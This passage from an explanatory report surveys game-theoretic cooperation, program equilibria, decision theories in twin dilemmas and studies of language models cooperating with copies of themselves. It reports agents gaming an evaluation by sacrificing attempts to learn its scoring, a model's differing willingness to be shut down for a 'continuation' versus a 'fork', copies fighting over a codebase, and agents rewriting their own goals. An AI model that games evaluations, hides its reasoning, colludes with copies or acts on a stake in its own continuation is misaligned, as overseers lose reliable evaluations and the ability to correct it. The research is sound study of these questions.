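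While a selfish A imitates tit-for-tat, it behaves exactly as a real tit-for-tat player would, so after hundreds of cooperative rounds B still thinks there is only a 10% chance that A is a real one.

A can keep pretending to be a committed reciprocator even if B knows that A is selfish, as long as A is not sure that B knows. B pretends to be deceived because B also benefits from the cooperation.

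Kreps and colleagues also considered agents that might enjoy mutual cooperation more than exploiting a partner, which would make them terminal cooperators. If each agent thinks there is a small chance that the other has this preference, both can cooperate until the last few rounds. But this is only one possible equilibrium, and it depends on each agent expecting the other to cooperate.

Selfish agents therefore gain by appearing to value cooperation for its own sake. This works only while others think that some agents really value it, because if *q* were zero, cooperation would unravel from the last round. The outcome also depends on what kind of unusual player agents think they might face. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that by changing that kind, a theorist can produce any of the folk theorem's outcomes, including the bad ones.

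Andreoni and Miller tested the theory with people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993). They varied whether players could build a reputation and how likely players thought their opponent was to be irrational or altruistic. The players' responses strongly supported the prediction.

Cooperation may be harder to maintain if agents learn by copying whatever has scored well. *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989) found that, in simulations with a fixed last round, partial cooperation could flourish for a long time, but defectors eventually wiped it out.

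### Programs that read each other

Software agents may be able to cooperate even in a single round, if they can read each other's code before they act. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined two people who each submit a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Each program can read the other's text. Both people submit this one:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

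The texts match, so both programs cooperate and get 3. If one person submits a different program, the original program defects because the texts differ. The new program then gets at most 1, so neither person gains by switching. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for such programs, in which reading the code once replaces repeating the game endlessly.

Exact matching is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program would make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

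*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot uses logical proof rather than running its opponent's code because two programs that each ran the other to predict its choice would never finish.

Two FairBots might seem stuck, each waiting for the other, but they cooperate:

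1. Suppose there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate. Each of them would find it, and both would then cooperate.
2. The logical system that the programs use can prove step 1. In other words, it can prove that if their cooperation is provable, they will cooperate.
3. By Löb's theorem, whenever such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.
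4. There is therefore a proof that both FairBots cooperate. They find it and cooperate.

No opponent can exploit FairBot, as long as the logical system proves only true statements. Unlike the exact-match program, FairBot can also cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages. But it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it could score 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues so designed PrudentBot, which also requires proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects before it cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against the program that always cooperates.

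Real programs can search only through proofs of limited length. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, showed that FairBot's strategy still works if the limit is large enough. They also found that a friendlier-looking program, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, defects against its own copy, because the same logic makes a prediction of defection self-fulfilling. They surveyed about 100 computer science students and faculty, and about 95% wrongly guessed that two copies of the FairBot-like program would defect against each other.

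Programs can also cooperate by running each other's code, if they have a way to stop. In *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018), each program cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that such programs are less fragile because they respond in the same way to opponents that behave identically.

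Understanding an unfamiliar program is hard in practice. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recounts a 2013 tournament in which the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models are now better at understanding code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. It is harder to predict what a program will do when it and its opponent are reading each other's code.

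### Why rational agents still fight

Agents can fail to reach a deal that would benefit all of them. One cause is private information. Suppose agents A and B both want the same ten processors, and each would lose the equivalent of one processor by fighting. A has an 80% chance of winning all ten if it is strong and a 40% chance if it is weak, but only A knows which it is. A therefore expects a net gain of seven processors from a fight if it is strong, and three if it is weak.

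B thinks there is an 80% chance that A is weak. If B offers A seven processors, A will accept whether it is strong or weak, and B will keep three. If B offers three, a weak A will accept and B will keep seven, but a strong A will fight and leave B with 1 on average. The lower offer is worth more to B on average (5.8 versus 3), so B makes it and risks a fight. If A is strong, both would have preferred a split of eight for A and two for B to the fight. A cannot convince B by saying that it is strong, because a weak A would say the same.

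Agents may also be unable to make binding promises. Suppose A and B are equally strong today, but A will control all ten processors tomorrow. A fight today would leave each with four processors on average, so both would prefer an even split of five each. But once A is in control, it will have no reason to keep a promise to share, so B does better to fight now.

Agents that can show evidence and make binding promises can avoid such fights. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* combines program-like commitments with conditional sharing of private information. Tewolde and colleagues describe contracts that change the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract could require an agent that defects alone to pay its partner 3 points. An agent would then get 2 points for defecting alone and 3 for cooperating alone, so each would do better by cooperating whatever the other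 did. But someone has to enforce the payment, just as agents that read each other's code have to trust that it is the code that will run.

Commitments can also cause conflict. If two agents each bind themselves to accept no less than seven of the ten processors, they can no longer agree on a split. Some agents may not want a deal at all. An agent that subtracts its partner's points from its own values mutual cooperation and mutual defection equally, at 0, so it loses nothing if cooperation breaks down.

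A selfish agent also has little reason to cooperate with a partner that can neither help nor harm it. If the agent would lose nothing when the partner stopped cooperating, *R* equals *P* and the threshold for *d* rises to 1, which no agent that discounts the future can reach.

Other agents may still protect the weaker one. In Glass's game, one player decides whether to share a sum equally or take it all, and the other can do nothing about it. Each player has a written strategy that the others can read. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what each of nine strategies would do when paired with each of the others. The strategy that shared only with others that would share with it came first, and the one that always took everything came last.

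Every player in this tournament had power in half of its rounds, so even a selfish player had reason to care how the others would treat it. A player that never had power would have to rely on others using strategies like Glass's Chivalry, which treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. Chivalry came third, but the second-place strategy took everything from players who always shared, because their generosity also rewards the selfish.

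## Does cooperation between copies need shared values?

Two agents that run on the same model may have a reason to cooperate even if neither can punish the other, learn its reputation or read its code. If they also have the same instructions, they will probably reason the same way and make the same choice, so neither can expect to defect while the other cooperates. Interactions between agents that share a model are becoming common, because many people build their agents on the same few leading models.

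### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin

Suppose an agent plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself with the same prompt. If the two always choose alike, the agent gets 3 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so even an agent that cares only about its own points seems to have reason to cooperate.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, called this kind of reasoning superrationality in the 1980s. A superrational player assumes that other superrational players will solve the same problem in the same way, and picks the option that would be best if they all picked it.

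The argument works only if the players face the same decision. The blog Technically Exists (2024) contrasts the twin dilemma with Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take only a closed box or also take an open box containing a small sum. A predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the open one. The predictor decides whether to fill the closed box, while the agent decides which boxes to take, so the agent cannot ask what would happen if both did the same thing.

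### Three decision theories

Philosophers disagree about whether the twin's likely choice should count when an agent decides. There are three main positions:

- Causal decision theory: an agent should choose the action that would cause the best results, and ignore anything its action merely indicates.
- Evidential decision theory: an agent should choose the action that it would be the best news to learn it had taken.
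- Functional decision theory: an agent should treat its choice as the output of a decision procedure, and pick the output that gives the best results wherever that procedure runs.

Let *p* be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice. For an evidential reasoner, cooperating brings 3 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, or 3*p* on average. Defecting brings 1 with probability *p* and 5 otherwise. The evidential reasoner cooperates when

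3*p* ≥ *p* + 5(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* ≥ 5/7, or about 71%.

At a *p* of 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 to this agent and defecting 1.4. At 0.6, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6.

A causal reasoner defects at any *p*. It cannot affect what its twin does, so it treats the twin's choice as fixed, and defecting scores higher whatever the twin does. Two causal reasoners therefore score 1 each, even if they are exact copies and know it.

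A functional reasoner cooperates with an exact copy because both run the same decision procedure and so must make the same choice, just as two calculators working out 2 + 2 must give the same answer even though neither affects the other. Functional and evidential reasoners can disagree when agents' choices match for another reason. Suppose two agents use unrelated procedures but match 90% of the time because their developers happened to train both on examples of cooperation. An evidential reasoner that knows only the 90% figure cooperates, but a functional reasoner defects if a different output from its own procedure would not change the other agent's choice.

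*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends the causal answer in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where neither player knows much about how the other decides. Copies of one model are a harder case because they may know a lot about each other's decision-making.

Even causal reasoners can cooperate if their actions affect how similar they appear. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), agents choose policies and then learn only how much the policies differ. An agent that switches to a more exploitative policy changes the difference its partner observes, and the partner's policy can respond by defecting. Observing this difference is similar to reading a partner's code but reveals much less.

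### Why this does not require shared values

The evidential reasoner in the calculation gives its twin's points no weight. It would take 5 points and leave the twin with nothing if it thought it could. If the twin started choosing by coin toss, *p* would fall to 1/2 and the reasoner would defect. Cooperating is still an unusual way for the reasoner to pursue its own points, because it does not cause the twin to cooperate and so does not cause the reasoner's gain.

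Concern for the twin lowers the threshold. If the agent gives its twin's points a weight of *a*, the same calculation gives

*p* ≥ 5(1 − *a*)/(7 − 3*a*).

A weight of 0.2 on the twin's payoff lowers the threshold for cooperating from 71% to 62.5%, and a weight of 0.5 lowers it to about 45%. An agent that cooperates when *p* is 65% may therefore care a little about its twin, or it may be selfish and have overestimated *p*.

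Copies of a model can also have rival goals, because developers may give each copy its own task and score it only on that task, as with the three Claude copies that fought over a codebase. Copies with different tasks are also less certain to make the same choices. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that two language-model agents are identical only if they have the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions.

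If only one of two selfish copies can win a prize, and they expect to choose alike, they would toss a coin for it instead of fighting over it. Correlated choice only spares them the fight, and each still wants the other to lose.

Giving copies opposed rewards can help researchers work out why they cooperate. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that an agent with a terminal concern for its group should keep helping a copy whose reward is opposed to its own, while an agent that helps because copies usually share its goals should stop. They add that copies may simply find it easier to coordinate, for instance by guessing where the others will look for a message board.

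### Can self-sacrifice be self-interested?

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents gave up their own chances in an evaluation so that others could learn how it worked. Many people took this as a sign that the agents were not self-interested. A forum post in August argued that selfish goals could explain this behavior, because each agent might have agreed to such a plan before knowing which agents would make the sacrifice.

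Suppose each of 100 agents has a 20% chance of passing. If one agent sacrifices its own attempt in order to find out how the scoring works, the chance for each of the other 99 rises to 50%. If a lottery picks that agent, each agent has a 99% chance of being spared before the draw, so its overall chance of passing is 49.5%. All 100 would therefore do better by binding themselves to the lottery.

The agent that loses the lottery now has a 20% chance if it backs out and none if it goes ahead. A causal reasoner that had not bound itself would back out. According to the post, an agent should go ahead anyway if it would have committed to the plan beforehand, even if there was never a lottery. The post compares this to a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which a coin lands against an agent and a stranger asks it for money. Had the coin landed the other way, the stranger would have given the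 agent a much larger sum, but only if it was the kind of agent that pays when it loses.

On this view, a sacrifice is evidence of altruism only if selfish agents would have refused to commit to it beforehand. Critics replied that the agents could not commit themselves and had no reason to expect another round. An agent could do better by supporting the plan and then dropping out if the lottery chose it.

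It is also unclear how training would produce agents that keep to such plans. If one of three agents sacrifices itself and the other two benefit, training rewards the two that made no sacrifice. The post's author suggested that the disposition could spread if a few agents acquired it by chance, recognised one another and helped only their own kind. One critic objected that this would not show that the agents were acting selfishly, because a gene can also spread by making an animal act against its own interests.

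The same sacrifice could come from causal reasoners that care about the group or from selfish agents that keep to plans they would have made in advance. One proposed test would tell them apart. An outsider tells the agents that it will roll a die. If the result is 1 to 5, it will help them, provided it predicts that they would have worked for it after a 6. The die lands on 6. Agents that keep to the best advance plan would do the work, but causal reasoners that care only about their group would have no reason to, since the group can no longer gain.

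### What reinforcement learning rewards

The most damaging objection to the post was that common forms of reinforcement learning lead to causal reasoning. Suppose a model cooperates in half of its runs against copies of itself. With the payoffs used here, a run that cooperates scores 1.5 on average and a run that defects scores 3. Defection scores above the average of 2.25, so training makes it more likely.

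As the model defects more often, its copies do too, and everyone's score falls. The average score is 3 when the model always cooperates, 1.29 when it cooperates in 10% of runs, and 1 when it never does. Training still leads the model away from cooperating because, like a causal reasoner, it compares the actions of individual runs while treating the copies' behaviour as fixed.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note from August 2026, tested this on the language model Kimi K2.6. The training used 32 versions of the twin dilemma, including ones about rival market stalls and two boats fishing one lake. In the basic version, cooperating took 1 point from the model and gave its copy 2. Early in training, Kimi reasoned at length about a stall's prices and decided to keep them high because its copy would do the same. After 70 steps of training,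 it still recognized the other vendor as a copy but cut its prices.

Kimi's opinions also changed after training. It became 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On a benchmark of 130 questions, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal and 2 changed the other way. In 20 attempts before training, Kimi never called cooperation in a twin dilemma irrational. Afterwards it did so 18 times.

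The forum poster then backed away from the earlier position, arguing that if training leads to causal reasoning, it should not produce agents that sacrifice themselves to keep to a plan they never actually made. The poster now found the July sacrifices puzzling.

This may concede too much, because the objection assumes that training includes enough situations of this kind, and the research note says that developers are very unlikely to train their products on twin dilemmas directly. Other training methods would favour cooperation. If developers created many variants of a model, let each play its own copy and kept the highest scorers, they would keep the cooperators, which would score 3 while defectors scored 1. A team reward would also favour mutual cooperation.

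Current models also do not generally endorse causal decision theory. In the note's tests, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100 when asked which theory was correct, though they may act differently from what they say. The answers are consistent with some agents keeping to plans they never made, but they don't show that this happened in July.

### *The AI in the Mirror*

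Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models behave differently when they believe they are playing against themselves. In each of the 20 rounds of a public goods game, a model received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. With two players, each point a player contributed gave 0.8 points back to that player and 0.8 to the partner. A selfish player would therefore contribute nothing in a single round, but if both contributed everything, each would get 16 points instead of 10.

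In their first two studies, Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. The prompt also either told the model to prioritise collective welfare, told it to maximise its own payoff, or gave only the rules. They ran 100 games for each combination of prompts.

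In the first study, the researchers reminded the models of the rules and the opponent's name in every round and asked for their reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes treated the reminders as hints, and in one game its response included a complaint about the seventh reminder. In the second study, they reworded the prompts, dropped the reminders and asked only for a number.

The table gives the average change in a model's contribution, out of 10, when it believed it was playing itself and both players had the same type of prompt.

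| Model | First study, collective | First study, selfish | Second study, collective | Second study, selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

When both models' prompts contained only the rules, the name changed contributions by about half a point or less. The largest change in either study was 4.18 points, when Qwen3 with a selfish prompt was paired with Llama 4 with a collective prompt. In the second study, no change exceeded 1.3 points. Only five or six of the nine prompt combinations in these studies produced statistically significant differences.

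Superrational players would contribute more to a copy whatever their prompt, since each gets 16 if both contribute everything. The selfish models in the first study fit this prediction, but the collective ones contributed less. Long and Teplica suggest that the collective models may have been wary of an opponent as capable as themselves. The much smaller effects in the second study show that the wording and reminders mattered a lot.

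In a third study, Long and Teplica used real copies. Four instances of the same model played 50 games together with each prompt, and the researchers again varied whether they told the models who their opponents were. With the collective prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more when told it was playing itself, and Llama 4 contributed up to 1.5 more. With the selfish prompt, Qwen3 also contributed up to 2.5 more, but Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

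Knowing an opponent's name can therefore change how much a model contributes, but not in a consistent direction. These studies don't isolate superrational reasoning either, because repeated rounds let players reward and punish each other, and the models rarely mentioned that they were playing themselves.

### Twin dilemmas with a single round

Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told them to maximise their own points. The prompt gave the similarity between the other agent's decision-making and the model's own, from 0% to 100%, and stated that both agents were independently pursuing their own points.

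Without information about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but stopped cooperating at higher levels.

The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the threshold differs from 5/7. The threshold also depends on what the model assumes the other agent does when their choices don't match. Most often, the models assumed that it would defect. Cooperating is then worth 2 times the similarity score and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold is 50%. If the other agent would do the opposite of what the model does in those cases, the threshold is 75%.

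Kundu and colleagues lowered the threshold from 50% to 20% by making a partner's cooperation worth 3 points more, and to about 10% by making it worth 7 more. Three of the five retested models then cooperated nearly every time once similarity reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. This fits the self-interested calculation. Models that cared more about similar agents might also behave this way, but the models' written reasoning gave little support to that explanation. They regularly mentioned their own gain and, at high similarity, superrational arguments, but rarely anyone else's welfare.

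Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the prompt said that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which are unrelated to how the other agent will choose. Some of this cooperation may therefore be a response to the word "similar". In practice, agents may have to judge similarity for themselves. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that infer it from past interactions.

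In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel separated the effect of correlated choices from the effect of being a copy. Across more than 200,000 decisions, seven models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy whose choices matched. This suggests that models cooperate with copies in such games because they expect them to make the same choice, and that being copies makes no further difference.

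Identity did matter when the other agent had no choice to make. Perrault and Wilder asked models to divide tasks and credits between themselves and another agent, which would not see the question. GPT-5.6 Sol was often willing to be shut down if an agent described as its "continuation" got 10,000 extra credits. It almost never did so for a "fork", although the descriptions were otherwise identical. The expected correlation was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

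In another version, Perrault and Wilder told the models that success meant a high average score over many simulated runs. This gave them a reason to favour copies, whose behaviour they could predict. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became more selfish instead. Only Claude Fable 5.1 responded as a superrational player might, by valuing credits for its copies more than credits for other agents.

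## Can cooperation that starts as useful become valued for its own sake?

This report has so far treated the agents' goals as fixed, but goals also have causes. People may love their friends because friendship helped their ancestors survive, and an AI system may value keeping its word because its developers rewarded it for doing so. In both cases the value arose because it was useful, but the person or system now values friendship or keeping its word for its own sake. Usefulness and terminal values can therefore both help explain the same act of cooperation.

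### The cause of a motive and its content

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) uses an animal spitting out a bitter berry as an example of a "vicarious selector", Donald Campbell's term for an inner criterion that stands in for natural selection by selecting in advance. Animals that disliked bitter food were less likely to die of poison, so the dislike spread. Poison explains why the dislike evolved, but the animal dislikes only the taste, so it will spit out a harmless bitter berry too. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) makes the same distinction by describing preferences as the proximate driver of behaviour and natural selection as the ultimate one.

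Whether an agent values cooperation for its own sake depends only on the content of its motive. But that value may not last once cooperation stops being useful, because selection or further training can remove it from later generations without any agent deciding to give it up.

### Helping relatives

The biologist William Hamilton worked out in 1964 when a gene for helping relatives can spread. Hamilton's rule is

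*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is what the helper loses and *b* is what the relative gains, both counted in offspring, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, and for first cousins it is 1/8. If helping costs one offspring and gives the relative three more, *rb* is 1.5 for a sibling, so the gene spreads. For a cousin it is 0.375, and the gene dies out.

Hamilton's rule does not specify a motive. A parent who gets up at night for a crying baby is thinking about the baby, not about copies of a gene. Parents can love an adopted child in the same way, although the rule does not explain why.

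Akdeniz and van Veelen explain in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (2021) that relatedness alone is not enough to favour helping, because relatives often compete with each other. Suppose the neighbourhood can support only a fixed number of young. If the helper has one fewer and its sibling has three more, two other young lose their places. If those two are unrelated to the helper, the gene for helping still gains 3 × 1/2 − 1 = 0.5. If they are as closely related to the helper as the sibling's young are, the gene loses another 2 × 1/2 = 1, for a net loss of 0.5. AI agents would face the same problem if developers ranked teammates against one another and kept the best, since each agent's help would raise a rival's score. Rewarding the team as a whole would avoid this.

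### People who keep their word

Hamilton's rule doesn't explain why people keep promises to strangers. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that moral feelings let people commit themselves to acts that won't benefit them when the time comes. Akdeniz and van Veelen defend this argument, which they think biologists have neglected.

Suppose A can walk away from B, which leaves each with 1 point, or trust B. If A trusts B, B can share and give each of them 3, or keep everything and get 5 while A gets nothing. A selfish B would keep everything, so A walks away. But if A can see that B's guilt would outweigh the 2 extra points, A trusts B and both get 3. B gives up 2 points by sharing, but the guilt still leaves B better off, because without it A would have walked away. This is true even if the two are unrelated and never meet again.

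The same mechanism can produce unpleasant motives. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split 10 points, and if the responder rejects the split, neither gets anything. A selfish responder would accept 1 point. A responder so prone to anger that it rejects anything below 4 will get 4 from a proposer who knows this, although its anger adds nothing to the total. Akdeniz and van Veelen accept that commitment can evolve even where it hurts the common good, and see this as a point in the theory's favour, since people are vengeful as well as honest. They add that hunter-gatherers are about as closely related within their groups as chimpanzees are, and don't meet each other more often. But humans plan ahead and work together more than chimpanzees do, which creates more chances to betray a partner.

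The philosopher David Gauthier made a related argument about rational choice in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A "straightforward maximiser" always picks the act that benefits it most. A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with partners it expects to cooperate, even when defecting would benefit it more. If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers get 3 from each other and 1 from the rest, while straightforward maximisers always get 1. Gauthier concluded that a rational person would become a constrained maximiser, and that keeping agreements would then be rational.

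Gauthier thought it was enough for people to be "translucent", meaning that others can judge their type better than chance but not perfectly. Suppose a population is half constrained maximisers and half straightforward maximisers, and the constrained maximisers recognise each other 80% of the time and otherwise defect. If straightforward maximisers fool them 20% of the time, constrained maximisers average 1.7 and straightforward ones 1.4. At 40%, the averages are 1.6 and 1.8, so straightforward maximisers do better. With these payoffs and an even split, constrained maximisers do better only if they recognise each other more than 2.5 times as often as straightforward maximisers fool them.

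Derek Parfit, another philosopher, agreed that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but denied that this makes it rational to act on it. For example, someone might benefit from becoming a person who always carries out threats, but if a victim ignores a threat to blow them both up, carrying it out is still irrational. Even if Parfit is right that keeping an agreement can be irrational, an agent with Gauthier's disposition would still keep it. Peter Danielson's objection in *Artificial Morality* (1992) is more directly about what such an agent would do. Danielson wrote players as computer programs and argued that a constrained maximiser could do better by exploiting anyone who cooperates unconditionally, much as PrudentBot does. On this view, the most advantageous disposition does not include general goodwill.

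### Why it matters whether others can see motives

Economists have since studied which preferences would spread if preferences determined choices, choices determined payoffs, and agents with higher payoffs left more successors. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari helped start this work in 1992. One of its main findings is that which preferences spread depends heavily on whether agents can see what their partners want.

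Alger illustrates this with two people who fish in the same lake. A fisher who puts in effort *x* while the other puts in *y* gets

(10 + *gy*)*x* − *x*²

points, where *g* is −1/2 because each fisher's effort leaves fewer fish for the other. Two selfish fishers each put in an effort of 4 and get 16. Now suppose one of them is spiteful and subtracts half of the other's points from its own. It fishes harder, at 4.52, and the selfish fisher sees this coming and cuts back to 3.87. The spiteful fisher gets 16.02 and the selfish one 14.98, so spite spreads.

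If *g* is positive instead, each agent's effort makes the other's more productive, as in a team. An agent then gains from visible concern for its partner, because the partner responds by working harder. Among agents that differ only in the weight they give each other's points, selection cannot displace a weight of *g*/(2 − *g*).

| | Shared lake (*g* = −1/2) | Teamwork (*g* = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
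| Stable weight on the partner's points | −0.2 | 0.33 |
| Points each at that weight | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Points each if both were selfish | 16 | 44.4 |

When agents can see each other's motives, selection produces concern for others where agents gain from each other's effort, and spite where they compete for resources or can live off each other's work.

When partners meet at random and cannot see each other's preferences, selection leads back to selfish behaviour. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved a version of this in 2007. A fisher whose spite is hidden still fishes too hard, at 4.5, but the other fisher no longer cuts back. The spiteful fisher gets 15.75, less than the 16 it would have got by fishing selfishly. Because a hidden motive changes only its owner's behaviour, the owner loses whenever the motive leads it away from the most profitable act.

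### A partly Kantian agent

In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) show that moral preferences can survive even when nobody can see them. They drop the assumption that partners meet at random, since people often deal with relatives, neighbours and members of their own culture, who are more likely than strangers to share their values. Alger and Weibull measure this tendency to meet one's own type with an index of assortativity, which is 0 if agents meet at random and 1 if they meet only their own type. For a rare type, the index is the probability of meeting another agent of that type.

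The agent that selection favours in their model maximises

(1 − *k*) × (its actual payoff) + *k* × (its payoff if its partner did the same as it does).

The agent is selfish when *k* = 0, and when *k* = 1 it follows a version of Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that one should act only on rules one could want everyone to follow. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) describes the agent as choosing as if each other person had a probability *k* of switching to its strategy. The agent need not believe that anyone will switch, which distinguishes it from the evidential reasoner facing a twin.

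In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 to this agent, since it would get 3 whether or not the partner copied it. Defecting is worth 5(1 − *k*) + *k*, or 5 − 4*k*, so cooperating is better when *k* is above 1/2 and equally good when *k* is exactly 1/2. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 3*k* and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold is 1/3. An agent with *k* above 1/2 therefore cooperates whatever its partner does. It may do so without any concern for the partner, because it values acting as it would want both of them to act.

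These thresholds assume that the agent can't randomise between cooperating and defecting. An agent with *k* = 1/2 and a cooperative partner would rather decide by tossing a coin, which is worth 3.125 to it, because cooperating or defecting for certain is worth only 3. If agents can randomise, two of them always cooperate with each other only when *k* is at least 2/3.

Selection favours the *k* that equals the index of assortativity, *s*. To see why, suppose everyone cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma and a few defectors appear. A defector meets another defector with probability *s* and a cooperator otherwise, so its average payoff is 5(1 − *s*) + *s*, or 5 − 4*s*. Cooperators average 3, so defectors do worse if *s* is above 1/2. The Kantian agent does the same calculation before it acts. If agents meet at random, *s* is 0, so the first defectors average 5 and selfishness takes over.

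For AI agents, meeting their own kind matters only if those meetings affect which systems survive. If developers kept the model variants that scored best against copies of themselves, they would keep the cooperators, and *s* would be 1. If they kept the variants that scored best against a random mixture, *s* would be close to 0.

Selection in this model acts only on behaviour, so, as Alger and Weibull acknowledge, it cannot remove a type that acts exactly as the Kantian agent does. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) likewise notes that assortative matching can select cooperation without agents consciously following the Golden Rule. An agent that cares about its partner and one that cooperates out of habit would do equally well if they behaved the same way. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect cooperation among agents that mostly meet their own kind, but a much weaker reason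 to expect any particular motive.

The agents in the model also can't tell what kind of partner they have met. If they could, loyalty to their own kind might do better than general morality. Suppose half of an agent's partners are its own kind, who cooperate with it, and half are outsiders. The table compares an agent that cooperates with everyone with one that cooperates only with its own kind.

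| What outsiders do | Cooperates with everyone | Cooperates only with its own kind |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 4 |
| Always defect | 1.5 | 2 |
| Cooperate only with agents that cooperate with them | 3 | 2 |

General cooperation wins only if outsiders can identify a loyalist and refuse to cooperate with it.

### Cooperating without looking

A weakness in Frank's argument is that a feeling others can see today may be gone when temptation arrives. Evolution could have produced people who are in love now and defect later. In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) focus instead on whether a person checks how much they would have to give up before helping, which is easier to observe. People trust a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper more than one who first asks how many pages it has.

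In each round of the model, player 1 receives an envelope containing the size of the temptation to defect. Player 1 chooses whether to open it, then cooperates or defects. Player 2 sees both choices and decides whether to end the relationship.

Suppose player 1 earns 1 point per round by cooperating, and each round has a 90% chance of leading to another if player 2 stays. A lasting relationship is then worth 10 points. Defecting earns 2 points in 90% of rounds and 30 points in the other 10%. Player 2 gains 1 point when player 1 cooperates and loses 20 when player 1 defects.

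If player 1 opens the envelope and finds 30 points, they will defect, because 30 is more than the relationship is worth. Player 2 would lose an average of 1.1 points a round with such a partner, so they leave as soon as player 1 opens an envelope. Player 1 can either defect straight away for an average of 4.8 points or never look and get 10. Not looking is better, even though player 1 will sometimes pass up 30 points without knowing it.

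In general, cooperation is stable without looking but unstable with looking when

average temptation ≤ value of the relationship < largest temptation.

Hoffman and colleagues also simulated players that learn or evolve, and some populations settled on not looking. In others, player 1 always defected and player 2 almost always left, an outcome that is stable whatever values the model uses. Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015) found in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* that not looking can also make someone a more attractive partner for a single interaction.

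Hoffman and colleagues conclude that authentic altruism is possible, because people who think only of the benefit to others earn trust that outweighs the occasional heavy loss. But their model doesn't require altruism. The payoffs are the same whether Player 1 leaves the envelope closed out of devotion, out of disgust at the idea of calculating, or as an instrumental policy for winning trust.

The model also assumes that nobody can look secretly. People reveal that they are looking when they hesitate or ask questions, but Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to show that people can't display love while still weighing what they give up for it. A software agent could privately check what it would lose by keeping a promise, unless others can read its reasoning or logs. If they can, they can also treat whether it checks as evidence about its motives.

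### Agents that rewrite or merge their goals

Software agents might acquire cooperative values without evolution, by rewriting their own goals. Instrumental convergence normally gives an agent reason to protect its current goals. But Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) note in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that an agent may change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then be more willing to make deals with it.

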